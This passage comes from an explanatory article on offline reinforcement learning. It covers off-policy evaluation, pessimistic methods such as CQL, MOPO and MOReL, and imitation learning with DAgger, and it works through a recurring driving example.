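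| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Importance sampling | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 | −0.60 | 0.52 |
| State-action ratios | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.01 |
| One-step world model | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Whole-trajectory diffusion | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The older methods were erratic. Importance sampling ranked the Pendulum policies mostly in the wrong order, and the doubly robust estimator did the same for the HalfCheetah policies. STITCH-OPE was the only method with a correlation above 0.6 on all five tasks. Goli and colleagues also measured the size of the errors and how much worse the top-ranked policy was than the best one. They say their method won 11 of the 15 comparisons, but by the printed figures it won only 10. Two other methods had smaller errors in their value estimates for HalfCheetah.

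They then replaced the robots' target policies with diffusion policies, which are common in robotics but don't provide the explicit action probabilities that importance sampling needs. STITCH-OPE was best or tied for best in six of nine comparisons.

When the Hopper data was narrower, coming only from an expert, the rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.51. Goli and colleagues warn that if the behaviour policy never takes many of the target policy's actions, the method may generate impossible trajectories and biased values. They leave open whether the method's advantages extend beyond robotics.

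### Choosing when the true value is unknown

The researchers measured accuracy by running the target policies, so these experiments can't show that a method is reliable when the true values are unknown. Goli and colleagues ran each policy 300 times. They also gave two competing methods, the state-action ratios and the whole-trajectory diffusion, the settings that brought their estimates closest to the true values, which should have helped those methods. The tests supporting STITCH-OPE's own settings also compare its estimates with true values. Someone with a new robot and only old records couldn't make that comparison. The theoretical guarantees don't require running the policy, but they depend on conditions that the records can't fully confirm, such as a rich enough value model.

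One can still choose sensibly between estimators that disagree. If the log includes action probabilities, the average weight and the effective sample size show whether weighting could work. With a few hundred effective trajectories, a doubly robust estimate is a good choice because its remaining error is mostly noise, which one can measure by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the records. With only three or four, the correction is mostly noise, so one has to rely on a learned value function or world model, and resampling won't reveal that model's bias.

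If several policies produced the log, one can also hide one policy's returns, estimate its value from the other policies' records, and compare the estimate with the hidden returns. This tests each estimator against a known answer and can help in choosing its settings. But somebody has already used the hidden policy, and an estimator that passes this test may still fail on a policy that differs more from those that supplied the data.

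Finding which records cause the disagreement also helps. With the coin-tossing driver's log, the faulty world model gives the fast driver 10.56, while the doubly robust estimate is 5.92. The whole difference comes from steps at the edge, so an engineer would know which predictions to check. Agreement between the two methods is less informative. With the careful driver's log, both give 10.56 because every weight is 0, which makes the doubly robust correction 0.

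## Does it help to assume the worst where data are thin?

Assuming the worst often helps if one can tell where the data are thin. The value of fast driving estimated from the careful driver's log was 10.56, and reweighting could not correct it. *Pessimism* means lowering the estimated value of states and actions that the data cover poorly, so that a policy isn't rated best just because nobody recorded what goes wrong with it. A related safeguard restricts the policy instead of changing the values.

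### Staying close to the behaviour policy

One can penalise a new policy $\pi$ for choosing differently from the behaviour policy $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,b(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint. The divergence is infinite if $\pi$ takes an action that $b$ never takes, so with only the careful driver's records, the new driver could never go fast at the centre.

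If $b$ drove fast on one centre step in a hundred, how often the new driver did so would depend on $\alpha$. The best policy under this formula chooses each action with probability proportional to $b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Suppose extrapolation error has put the value of a fast step at 15, while careful driving has the correct value of about 9.6. With $\alpha = 2$, the new driver goes fast on 13 percent of centre steps. With $\alpha = 1$, the constraint is too weak to offset the error, and the new driver goes fast on 69 percent.

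*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares this formula with other constraints. One draws a few actions from an estimate of $b$ and takes the action with the highest value. With ten draws, the candidates would include a fast step only about one time in ten.

### Lowering the value of unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value function instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training error:

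$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\,Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim b}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy under evaluation, or one that favours the actions with the highest current estimates. The first term pushes down the values of actions that $\mu$ prefers and pushes up those of recorded actions. If a table stores the values, setting the derivative to zero gives

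$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

If only one centre step in a hundred is fast in the records used to judge the fast driver, each update lowers the value of a fast step by $99\alpha$. With the coin-tossing driver's records, the reduction is only $\alpha$. Actions that $b$ takes more often than $\mu$ get values that are too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the judged policy's average value in each recorded state doesn't exceed the true one if $\alpha$ is large enough to cover the sampling error.

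"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that its method, CQL, often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods. On several datasets of human behaviour, CQL was the only method tested that beat simple imitation.

But the formula compares actions within a state and doesn't account for how rare that state is. At the edge of the road both actions do the same thing, so nothing in the formula lowers either value, even though the careful driver's log contains only ten steps there. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the finished policy may encounter unfamiliar states when it runs.

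### Penalising a world model where it may be wrong

A world model makes it possible to penalise states as well. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy inside the model but replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model's prediction may be.

In the faulty road model, where cars nearly always recover from the edge, the fast driver spends 1.94 discounted steps there and the careful driver 0.09. Fast driving is ahead by 0.60, so a penalty on each step at the edge restores the right choice if it exceeds

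$$\frac{0.60}{1.94 - 0.09} \approx 0.33.$$

This correction is much too small to make the scores accurate. The penalty would have to be 2.40 to lower the fast driver's score to its true value of 5.92, and 3.89 to lower the careful driver's to 9.61.

The theory behind MOPO calls for a larger penalty. It sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma$ times the largest possible value, which is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$ here, and requires $u$ to be at least the model's true error, which is 0.45 in total variation. With $u = 0.45$, the penalty is $10.8 \times 0.45 = 4.86$, which is enough to make both scores lower bounds.

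Where the penalty falls matters more than its size. The same penalty in every state, including the ditch, would lower both drivers' scores equally, so fast driving would still score higher.

### Ending the rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair counts as known if one can guarantee that the model's error there is below a threshold. Any unknown pair sends the simulation to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves:

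$$s' = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT},\\ \text{a draw from } \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} -\kappa & \text{if } s = \text{HALT},\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the engineer marks the edge as unknown, the false recovery rate no longer matters, because the simulation never uses it. A milder version in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the final state a reward of zero. On the road, all of these choices put careful driving first:

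| Method | Careful driver's score | Fast driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9.61 | 5.92 |
| Faulty model, no penalty | 9.96 | 10.56 |
| Penalty of 0.33 at the edge | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Penalty of 4.86 at the edge | 9.53 | 1.13 |
| HALT with a reward of 0 | 9.26 | 3.97 |
| HALT with a reward of −1.2 | 8.37 | −3.91 |

Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard stop because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. In practice the two methods are similar. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL uses much the same kind of model as MOPO and adds early termination when several learned models disagree strongly.

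### Why the data need to cover only one policy

Without pessimism, one overrated policy is enough to spoil a search, so the model has to be accurate for every candidate. Pessimism removes this requirement. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true value, $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its penalised value in the model, and $\epsilon(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of $u$ over its visits there. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, then

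$$J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi) \;\le\; \tilde J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi).$$

The factor of two covers the case in which the model already underrates the policy and the penalty lowers its score again. Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised value. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi).$$

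The final term depends only on how well the model predicts $\pi$. In the road example, comparing with careful driving guarantees that the chosen policy is worth at least $9.61 - 2 \times 0.43 = 8.75$. The fast driver's poor coverage doesn't weaken this guarantee.

MOReL has a similar one. If the model is exact in its known region, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

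where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $T$ is the time at which the best policy first enters the unknown region. For the careful driver, who takes a long time to reach the edge, this comes to 1.98. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Both original guarantees assume that the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes this assumption and proves a version of MOReL's guarantee for learned rewards.

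### What caution costs

If the model had been right and cars at the edge did recover 95 percent of the time, fast driving would be the better policy, worth 10.56 against 9.96. But the careful driver's log would still have almost as little data from the edge. An engineer who applied the same penalty of 4.86 would therefore reject fast driving, because pessimism penalizes unfamiliar policies whether they are dangerous or good.

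The scores are also poor estimates of a policy's value. With the theoretical penalty, the fast driver scores 1.13 instead of 5.92. A hospital that compared such a score for a new treatment rule with the measured results of current practice would be biased towards current practice. If it compared two unfamiliar rules, the ranking might reflect how many similar patients were in the records rather than which rule was better.

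Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The penalty improved MOPO's score on 11 of the datasets. On the other, a mixture of expert and weaker data for a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without it, while plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the data.

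MOPO can also produce policies that outperform the data they were trained on. When Yu and colleagues used recordings of a running robot to teach it to jump, the learned policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use longer stretches of recorded rewards to offset excessive pessimism. This pulls the estimates towards the behaviour policy's value, a kind of bias that hid the danger of fast driving in the driving example. They say that their method does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

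### Improving only once

Many algorithms alternate between estimating the current policy's value and improving the policy, often thousands of times. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried doing each step only once. They estimated the behaviour policy's value function, which is easy because the data come from that policy, and then made a single constrained improvement.

For this method, 8.70 is the right value for a fast step because it is calculated with careful driving afterwards. This is lower than 9.61, so a careful driver has no reason to start driving fast.

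The simple method beat the best published results of the repeated ones on most of the D4RL tasks they tried. They also ran all the versions with the same code and the same constraint:

| Data for the hopping robot | One improvement | Several, each fully trained | Many small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
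| Random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons for the failures of repeated improvement. As the policy moves away from the data, its value becomes harder to estimate. The algorithm also reuses the same data, and therefore much the same errors. If the error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ in each update stays fixed, the estimate is

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\varepsilon(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\varepsilon(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,\varepsilon(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

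where the sum starts from $s_0 = s$ and $a_0 = a$. The errors act as extra rewards, and each round of improvement steers the policy towards them. To test this, the researchers trained new value functions on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The tendency to overestimate disappeared, although the estimates still became less accurate as the policy moved away.

Improving the policy once isn't enough when an action helps only if later actions change too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend repeated improvement for large datasets with good coverage, and a single improvement step when the behaviour policy is already fairly good but its data are narrow. In their tests on a running robot, the single step did better once surprisingly little data from a better policy was added to random data. They have no theory that predicts which approach will do better.

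### Limiting each change

The Deep SPI algorithm of Delgrange and colleagues allows many improvements but keeps each one small. For every state and action, the new policy's probability divided by the old one's must lie between $2 - C$ and $C$, where $C$ is less than $1/\gamma$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, $C$ must be below 1.11. After one update, a driver who went fast on half of all centre steps could go fast on 44 to 56 percent of them.

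If the new policy makes each action at most $C$ times as likely, it makes a sequence of $t$ actions at most $C^t$ times as likely, while discounting multiplies the sequence's weight by $\gamma^t$. The sum of $(\gamma C)^t$ over all $t$ is finite only if $C$ is below $1/\gamma$. Within this limit, the model's average error on the old policy's data bounds the error in the new policy's value. The bound is proportional to $1/(1/D - \gamma)$, where $D$ is the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities after the update. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound at $D = 1.1$ is 11 times as loose as for an unchanged policy.

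Deep SPI's practical algorithm discourages larger policy changes but doesn't forbid them. It matched or beat two established methods on 57 Atari games. A variant that trained its policy entirely inside the world model learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than either method's. Deep SPI also collects new data after each update, so these results don't show that small changes are enough with a fixed dataset.

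### Penalising rare data: a heart-pump example

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, propose a method called GORMPO, which measures how common a predicted situation is in the data. A density estimator $p_\theta$ gives a likelihood to each predicted next state $\hat s'$ together with the action $a$ that led to it, and the penalty grows as this falls below a threshold $\tau$:

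$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda \tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p_\theta(\hat s', a),\, 0)\big).$$

The comparison covered five estimators. Kernel density estimation measures how close a prediction is to the recorded cases. The other four are neural networks: a variational autoencoder, a normalising flow called RealNVP, a diffusion model and a neural differential equation.

One medical dataset covers patients on a mechanical pump for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood. The task is to reduce the pump's support while keeping the patient stable. The data are thinnest where a mistake would be most dangerous, because few recorded patients had too little support.

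The neural differential equation was best at separating real records from artificially altered records. Among the GORMPO versions, it also had the highest reward for patient stability and the fewest large changes in pump level. The penalties from the autoencoder and the diffusion model stayed at zero throughout training, and patients were less stable under their policies. A competing method had a higher stability reward than any GORMPO version, but it changed the pump level more often and mostly did not reduce support. No method was best on all three measures.

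Tumay and colleagues evaluated these policies only in a learned simulator, over six hours of predicted treatment. They say that this limits what they can conclude about safety for real patients. One author works for the pump's manufacturer, which also helped fund the research.

They also removed between 22 and 27.5 percent of the data for three simulated robot tasks, mostly from an unsafe region. For the running robot, adding the autoencoder's penalty to a basic world-model method raised its score by 41 percent, from 63.7 to 89.9. But an existing method that penalises disagreement between models scored 104.0 without GORMPO.

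Adding GORMPO to that stronger method raised the hopping robot's score by 18.7 percent, from 95.2 to 113.0. The evidence is weak, because each figure is an average of three runs and the scores without GORMPO had a standard deviation of 24.5. Two runs near 113 and one near 60 would give about that average and standard deviation. For a walking robot, the neural differential equation lowered the score from 116.0 to 49.2, while the other four estimators raised it slightly.

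Better detection of unusual data usually went with better policies, except for the hopping robot, where the diffusion model was worst at telling usual from unusual data but still tied for the best policy. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the model gave such low likelihoods that the penalty was nearly always close to its maximum, which may have kept the policy cautious.

### Can the uncertainty estimate be trusted?

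The main objection to pessimism is that the uncertainty estimate comes from the same data as the model. If several networks are trained on the careful driver's log, they may all predict the same recovery rate at the edge as at the centre, 0.95. The penalty, which depends on their disagreement, would then be zero. The two GORMPO estimators whose penalties stayed at zero failed in a similar way, and safety filters that rely on a model's uncertainty can fail this way too.

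The guarantees don't resolve this, because they assume that $u$ is at least the true error. Yu and colleagues' practical version trains several models and uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts, which they acknowledge has no such guarantee. It also combines uncertainty from limited data with real randomness. On the road, a fast step at the centre has a more random outcome than the faulty model predicts at the edge, so the penalty would be larger at the centre, where the model is right. Tumay and colleagues' guarantee allows for errors in the density estimate, but it assumes a limit on those errors everywhere, including where there are no data to check it.

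A rough estimate of the error may be enough for choosing between policies. With $\lambda = 10.8$, an estimated error of about 0.03 at the edge is enough to correct the choice, although the true error is 0.45. If one network predicted a recovery rate of 0.95 and another 0.91, their disagreement of 0.04 would be a large enough estimate, as long as they agreed about the centre. This doesn't help if the networks agree completely, or if someone needs the policy's actual value.

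Counting avoids the problem when there are few states. With ten recorded steps at the edge, the true recovery rate can differ from the observed one by up to 0.43, using a standard 95 percent bound (Hoeffding's inequality). With a thousand steps at the centre, the margin is 0.04. Camera images almost never repeat, so a density estimator has to replace the count, and the estimator can also be wrong.

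Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, object that uncertainty penalties also distort what the policy is trying to achieve. They train a classifier to distinguish recorded transitions from simulated ones and use it to estimate

$$\log\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat P(s' \mid s,a)},$$

which lowers the reward when the model makes an outcome too likely and raises it when the model makes the outcome too unlikely. They even add a reward for departing from the behaviour policy, because they think that training on its data holds the new policy back. Their method did as well as or better than others on various benchmarks. But the classifier has no real examples from states outside the records, so its corrections there are guesses as well.

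Constraining the policy relies less on knowing where a model is wrong, and improving the policy only once avoids estimating the new policy's value. Someone still has to choose how strong to make the constraint. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose among six settings by running the resulting policies in the simulator, and Tumay and colleagues used 100 simulated episodes to choose $\lambda$. With a real patient or car, such trials would be the experiments that offline methods are meant to avoid.

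## When does collecting new data remove the mismatch?

Running the new policy produces data from the states it visits, so a model fitted to that data no longer has to extrapolate to those states. This removes the mismatch until that policy changes, but it doesn't help with better policies that nobody has tried. Researchers first worked out much of this for imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's actions instead of estimating values.

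### A van that never saw a mistake corrected

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from around 1990, describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input and learned to match the steering of a person driving at about four miles per hour.

Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the images included no examples of getting back there from the side. When the network drove by itself, it would sometimes stray and have no example to imitate. Pomerleau shifted and rotated every image in software to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. He used a simple formula to adjust the steering for each new image so that the van would still head for the point the driver had been aiming at. After about five minutes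 of this training, ALVINN could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

This worked without any new driving because Pomerleau knew how the road would look from a different position and what the driver should do there. Few other problems allow this. For example, nobody can alter a patient's record to show how the same patient would have responded if sicker.

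Even on the road, the artificial images could show only what the camera had already seen. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side but stayed on the road. An earlier version learned from 1,200 simulated scenes instead. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that this version had trouble with sharp curves if the simulated roads were straighter than the real one.

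### How one error leads to many

Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and a drive lasts $T$ steps. If errors didn't affect later states, the imitator would make $T\varepsilon$ of them on average. But one error may take the car to a state the expert never visited, and the imitator could be wrong at every step from then on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's extra loss over the expert can therefore grow with the square of $T$, and is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ if the loss at each step is at most 1.

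For example, suppose an imitator has an error rate of 0.1 percent and never recovers from an error. It then averages 4.9 bad steps in a drive of 100 steps, instead of 0.1, and 18.8 in a drive of 200 steps. The average reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$ if all the errors come at the start. An imitator that is wrong on 10 percent of first steps, and on none of the expert's later states, has the same average error rate of 0.1 percent over 100 steps, but one drive in ten is bad from the beginning, so it averages ten bad steps per drive.

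### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's drives.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

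If the policy drifts to the edge of the road, the next round of training will include the expert's advice for that position. In early rounds, the expert can also take over at random times, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach places a better policy never would.

Write $L(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total cost and $\pi^*$ for the expert. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the imitator's *own* states, then

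$$L(\pi) \le L(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single error can cost if the expert drives from the next step on. The proof replaces the expert with the imitator one step at a time and adds up the losses, much like the earlier calculation of the gap between the careful and the fast driver. There, one fast step followed by careful driving cost 0.92 points. Someone who imitates the careful driver but goes fast on one centre step in a hundred therefore loses only about 0.09 points in total.

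Each retraining changes the states the policy visits, but DAgger still produces at least one policy that makes few errors on its own states, provided some policy fits the combined data well. It relies on a *no-regret* learning method, whose average error over all rounds approaches that of the best single policy for the combined data. Each round's error is measured on the states that the current policy visits, so a low average means that the policies do well on their own states on average, and at least one must do as well as that average. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

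The bound is linear in $T$ only if $u$ stays small, so the expert must be able to recover from the imitator's errors. In the driving example, no driver can get out of the ditch. Without discounting, the careful driver stays on the road for 202 steps on average, and a single fast step at the centre loses 28.8 points instead of 0.92. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally lack.

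Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space. An imitator that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. A policy trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually hands control from the expert to the learned policy, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy never fell after 15 rounds of one lap each.

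In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained only on the expert's own play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they learned to get free by training on the actions the expert chose for those situations.

Asking an expert about thousands of states takes a lot of the expert's time. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) proposes a way to use additional offline data when expert data are scarce.

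### Does a longer task always make imitation harder?

The square of $T$ comes from counting errors step by step, but one can also count whole drives. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the imitator would disagree with the expert at least once during one of the expert's drives. The two visit the same states until they disagree, so the imitator loses at most $\delta R$ on average, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, $\delta$ can be as large as $T\varepsilon$. If each step can earn at most 1, $R$ is $T$ and the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$.

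But $\delta$ doesn't have to grow with $T$. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state and follows one of 1,000 candidate policies. After 1,000 recorded drives, we can discard every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. With 95 percent confidence, all the remaining candidates have a $\delta$ below 1 percent, however many steps a drive takes. The loss then grows in proportion to $T$ if every step earns a reward, and doesn't grow with $T$ if the only reward is 1 for arriving.

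Foster, Block and Misra (2024) developed this kind of argument much further. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), Foster, Block and Misra showed that task length may do no harm if the imitator is trained with the log loss, which is common for models of text.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. A given error rate per step can still add $T^2\varepsilon$ to the total loss, but longer drives also contain more examples, so the same number of drives can produce a lower error rate. But the calculation with 1,000 candidates requires the expert's policy to be among them. The imitator in the racing game was a linear model with a tiny image as input, and it probably couldn't match the human's steering exactly however many laps it was trained on. New data from the imitator's own driving are most useful in such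 cases, because they show which of its unavoidable errors matter.

### Small steering errors can grow exponentially

An imitator can exactly match an expert's choice between "careful" and "fast", but not a steering angle, which could be 3.2 degrees or 3.2001. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a model can learn a continuous function to within a tiny error and still have no chance of giving exactly the right output. The imitator then disagrees with the expert on every drive, so $\delta$ is 1 and the argument above gives no useful bound.

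The errors can also grow much faster than the square of the horizon. For a simplified illustration, let $x$ be a car's distance from the centre line and $u$ the steering. There are two possible cars, and the second has its steering reversed:

$$\text{first car: } x' = 0.5x + u, \qquad \text{second car: } x' = 0.5x - u.$$

If nobody steers, both cars halve their deviation $x$ from the line at every step. An expert steers the first car with $u = -0.6x$ and the second with $u = 0.6x$, which shrinks the deviation to a tenth of its size per step in both cars. But using the first car's rule in the second car gives $x' = 1.1x$, so the deviation grows by 10% per step. If all the recorded drives stay exactly on the line, they don't show which car was driven. An imitator that guesses wrong turns a deviation of one millimetre into 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

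Here the imitator could leave the wheel alone. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a harder problem in which doing nothing would copy the recorded actions poorly. They prove that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor proportional to $1.05^T$ after $T$ steps, up to a ceiling. The value of $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result covers every method of learning from the expert's records, including offline reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy reacts smoothly to the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of noise.

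More complicated policies can avoid this. Some robots use *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions before observing the state again. During a chunk, the policy can't amplify its own small deviations by reacting to them. In a simulation of the hard problem, policies based on diffusion models did better than plain imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. But sending no control signal eventually did better than any of the learned policies, which suggests that the problem is unusual.

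Plain imitation also works if the expert's drives are spread widely enough around the intended path. ALVINN's shifted images served a similar purpose. Without that spread, if the system is unstable when left alone, the error of any method that uses only the expert's records grows exponentially in the worst case. All these results assume that the imitator doesn't know how the system responds. In the example with two cars, a single real step away from the centre line would show which way the steering works.

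### Correcting a world model with the policy's own data

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) applies DAgger to world models. Its algorithm finds the best policy according to the current model, runs it in the real system, adds the results to the data, refits the model and repeats. It doesn't need an expert to label the states, because the next state observed in the real system serves as the label.

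In the road example, suppose an engineer starts with the faulty model in which cars recover from the edge 95 percent of the time. Fast driving is the better policy under that model, so the engineer tries it. Each trip visits the edge twice on average and ends in the ditch. Fast driving is actually better only if cars recover more than about 91 percent of the time, so an engineer who estimates the recovery rate by counting what happened at the edge will nearly always correct the choice after just one trip.

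A fixed dataset offers no such correction. In Ross and Bagnell's analysis, a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal in a model fitted to fixed data satisfies

$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\pi') + \frac{C^{\hat\pi} + C^{\pi'}}{2}\,K\,\varepsilon$$

for any other policy $\pi'$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average one-step error on the data, $K$ grows with the square of the effective horizon, and $C$ is the concentrability coefficient from earlier, which is large if the data rarely include what a policy does. $C^{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because nobody can hope to match a policy that the data don't cover. But $C^{\hat\pi}$ depends on a policy that the planner chooses only after seeing the model, and the planner may well choose one that goes where the data are thin.

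With repeated data collection, $C^{\hat\pi}$ disappears from the bound:

$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\pi') + C^{\pi'}\,K\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error over all rounds, and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the sequence. The last policy usually does well too, but Ross and Bagnell guarantee this only if the policies eventually visit similar states.

### Why the current policy's data are not enough

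In each round, only half the data come from the current policy. The other half come from a fixed source of exploration, ideally one that resembles a good policy.

Suppose the engineer's records came only from the fast driver. With no data on careful driving at the centre, the model might predict that careful driving makes the car slide as often as fast driving does, with probability 0.3. Careful driving would then seem to be worth 5.11, less than the 5.92 for fast driving. The planner would choose fast driving again, and the new trips would confirm that it is worth 5.92. The model would be right about the policy in use, but the engineer would never discover that careful driving is worth 9.61.

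The exploration data also have to remain a large share of the total. If a model is too simple to fit everything, it will fit the most common records and fit the rest poorly. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used an expert's demonstrations only in the first round, so the demonstrations' share of the data shrank with each later round.

Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of 21 numbers. One task was to hover despite random disturbances, with either no delay in the controls or a delay of one step, which the model couldn't represent properly. The other was to circle a point four times with the nose facing inwards. They repeated each experiment 20 times:

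| Task | Steps recorded per round | Rounds | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, one-step delay | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Circle | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

The experiments used three sources of exploration data: small random changes around the intended path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. DAgger did better than fitting a model to exploration data alone with all three. In each hovering test, the model fitted to exploration data alone did well with only one of the sources, while DAgger eventually did well with every source. DAgger also outperformed the expert controller in hovering, because the controller relied on a model accurate only near the intended position. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off.

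DAgger can still fail if no available model fits the combined data. The training error then stays high, so the engineer can see that a better model is needed, whereas with fixed data the training error may not reveal the problem.

### The cost of trying a policy

DAgger requires running many untried policies, which off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid. This does little harm in a racing game, because the game puts a kart that falls off the track back in the middle. On a real road, collecting the data that corrects the model can put a car in a ditch.

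Letting a person take over when something goes wrong can limit the damage, but it also changes the data. Suppose a safety driver saves nine out of ten cars headed for the ditch and returns them to the centre. Cars at the edge now get back to the centre 95 percent of the time. If the log doesn't mark the rescues, a model fitted to it will have the same error that made fast driving look better. Even if the log marks them, someone still has to judge what would have happened without the rescue. The safety driver's actions are more useful for imitation, since they show how to recover.

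Staged trials start with a few runs under easy conditions and expand only if these go well. After 300 drives without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 percent per drive, at 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to the conditions of the trial. Moving from dry roads in daylight to rain at night changes the distribution of states again, and the earlier drives may be of little use for estimating the accident rate there.

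A third approach is to change the policy only slightly each time. If the careful driver goes fast on one centre step in a hundred, falls rise from about 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand steps on the road. That increase is too small to notice in a thousand steps. But the engineer can look at what followed the ten or so fast steps, and will probably see about three slides where careful driving would have caused almost none. Spreading out the fast steps doesn't make any one of them safer, since a hundred of them lead to about 15 falls either way, but it lets the engineer stop after the first ten.

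Recent experiments support combining small changes with new data, though mostly in settings where failure does little harm. These include the earlier results from Kieto's battle game (2026) and Delgrange and colleagues' Atari games (2025). Losing a game harms nobody, so neither experiment measured how much damage a policy does while people are still finding out whether it is safe.

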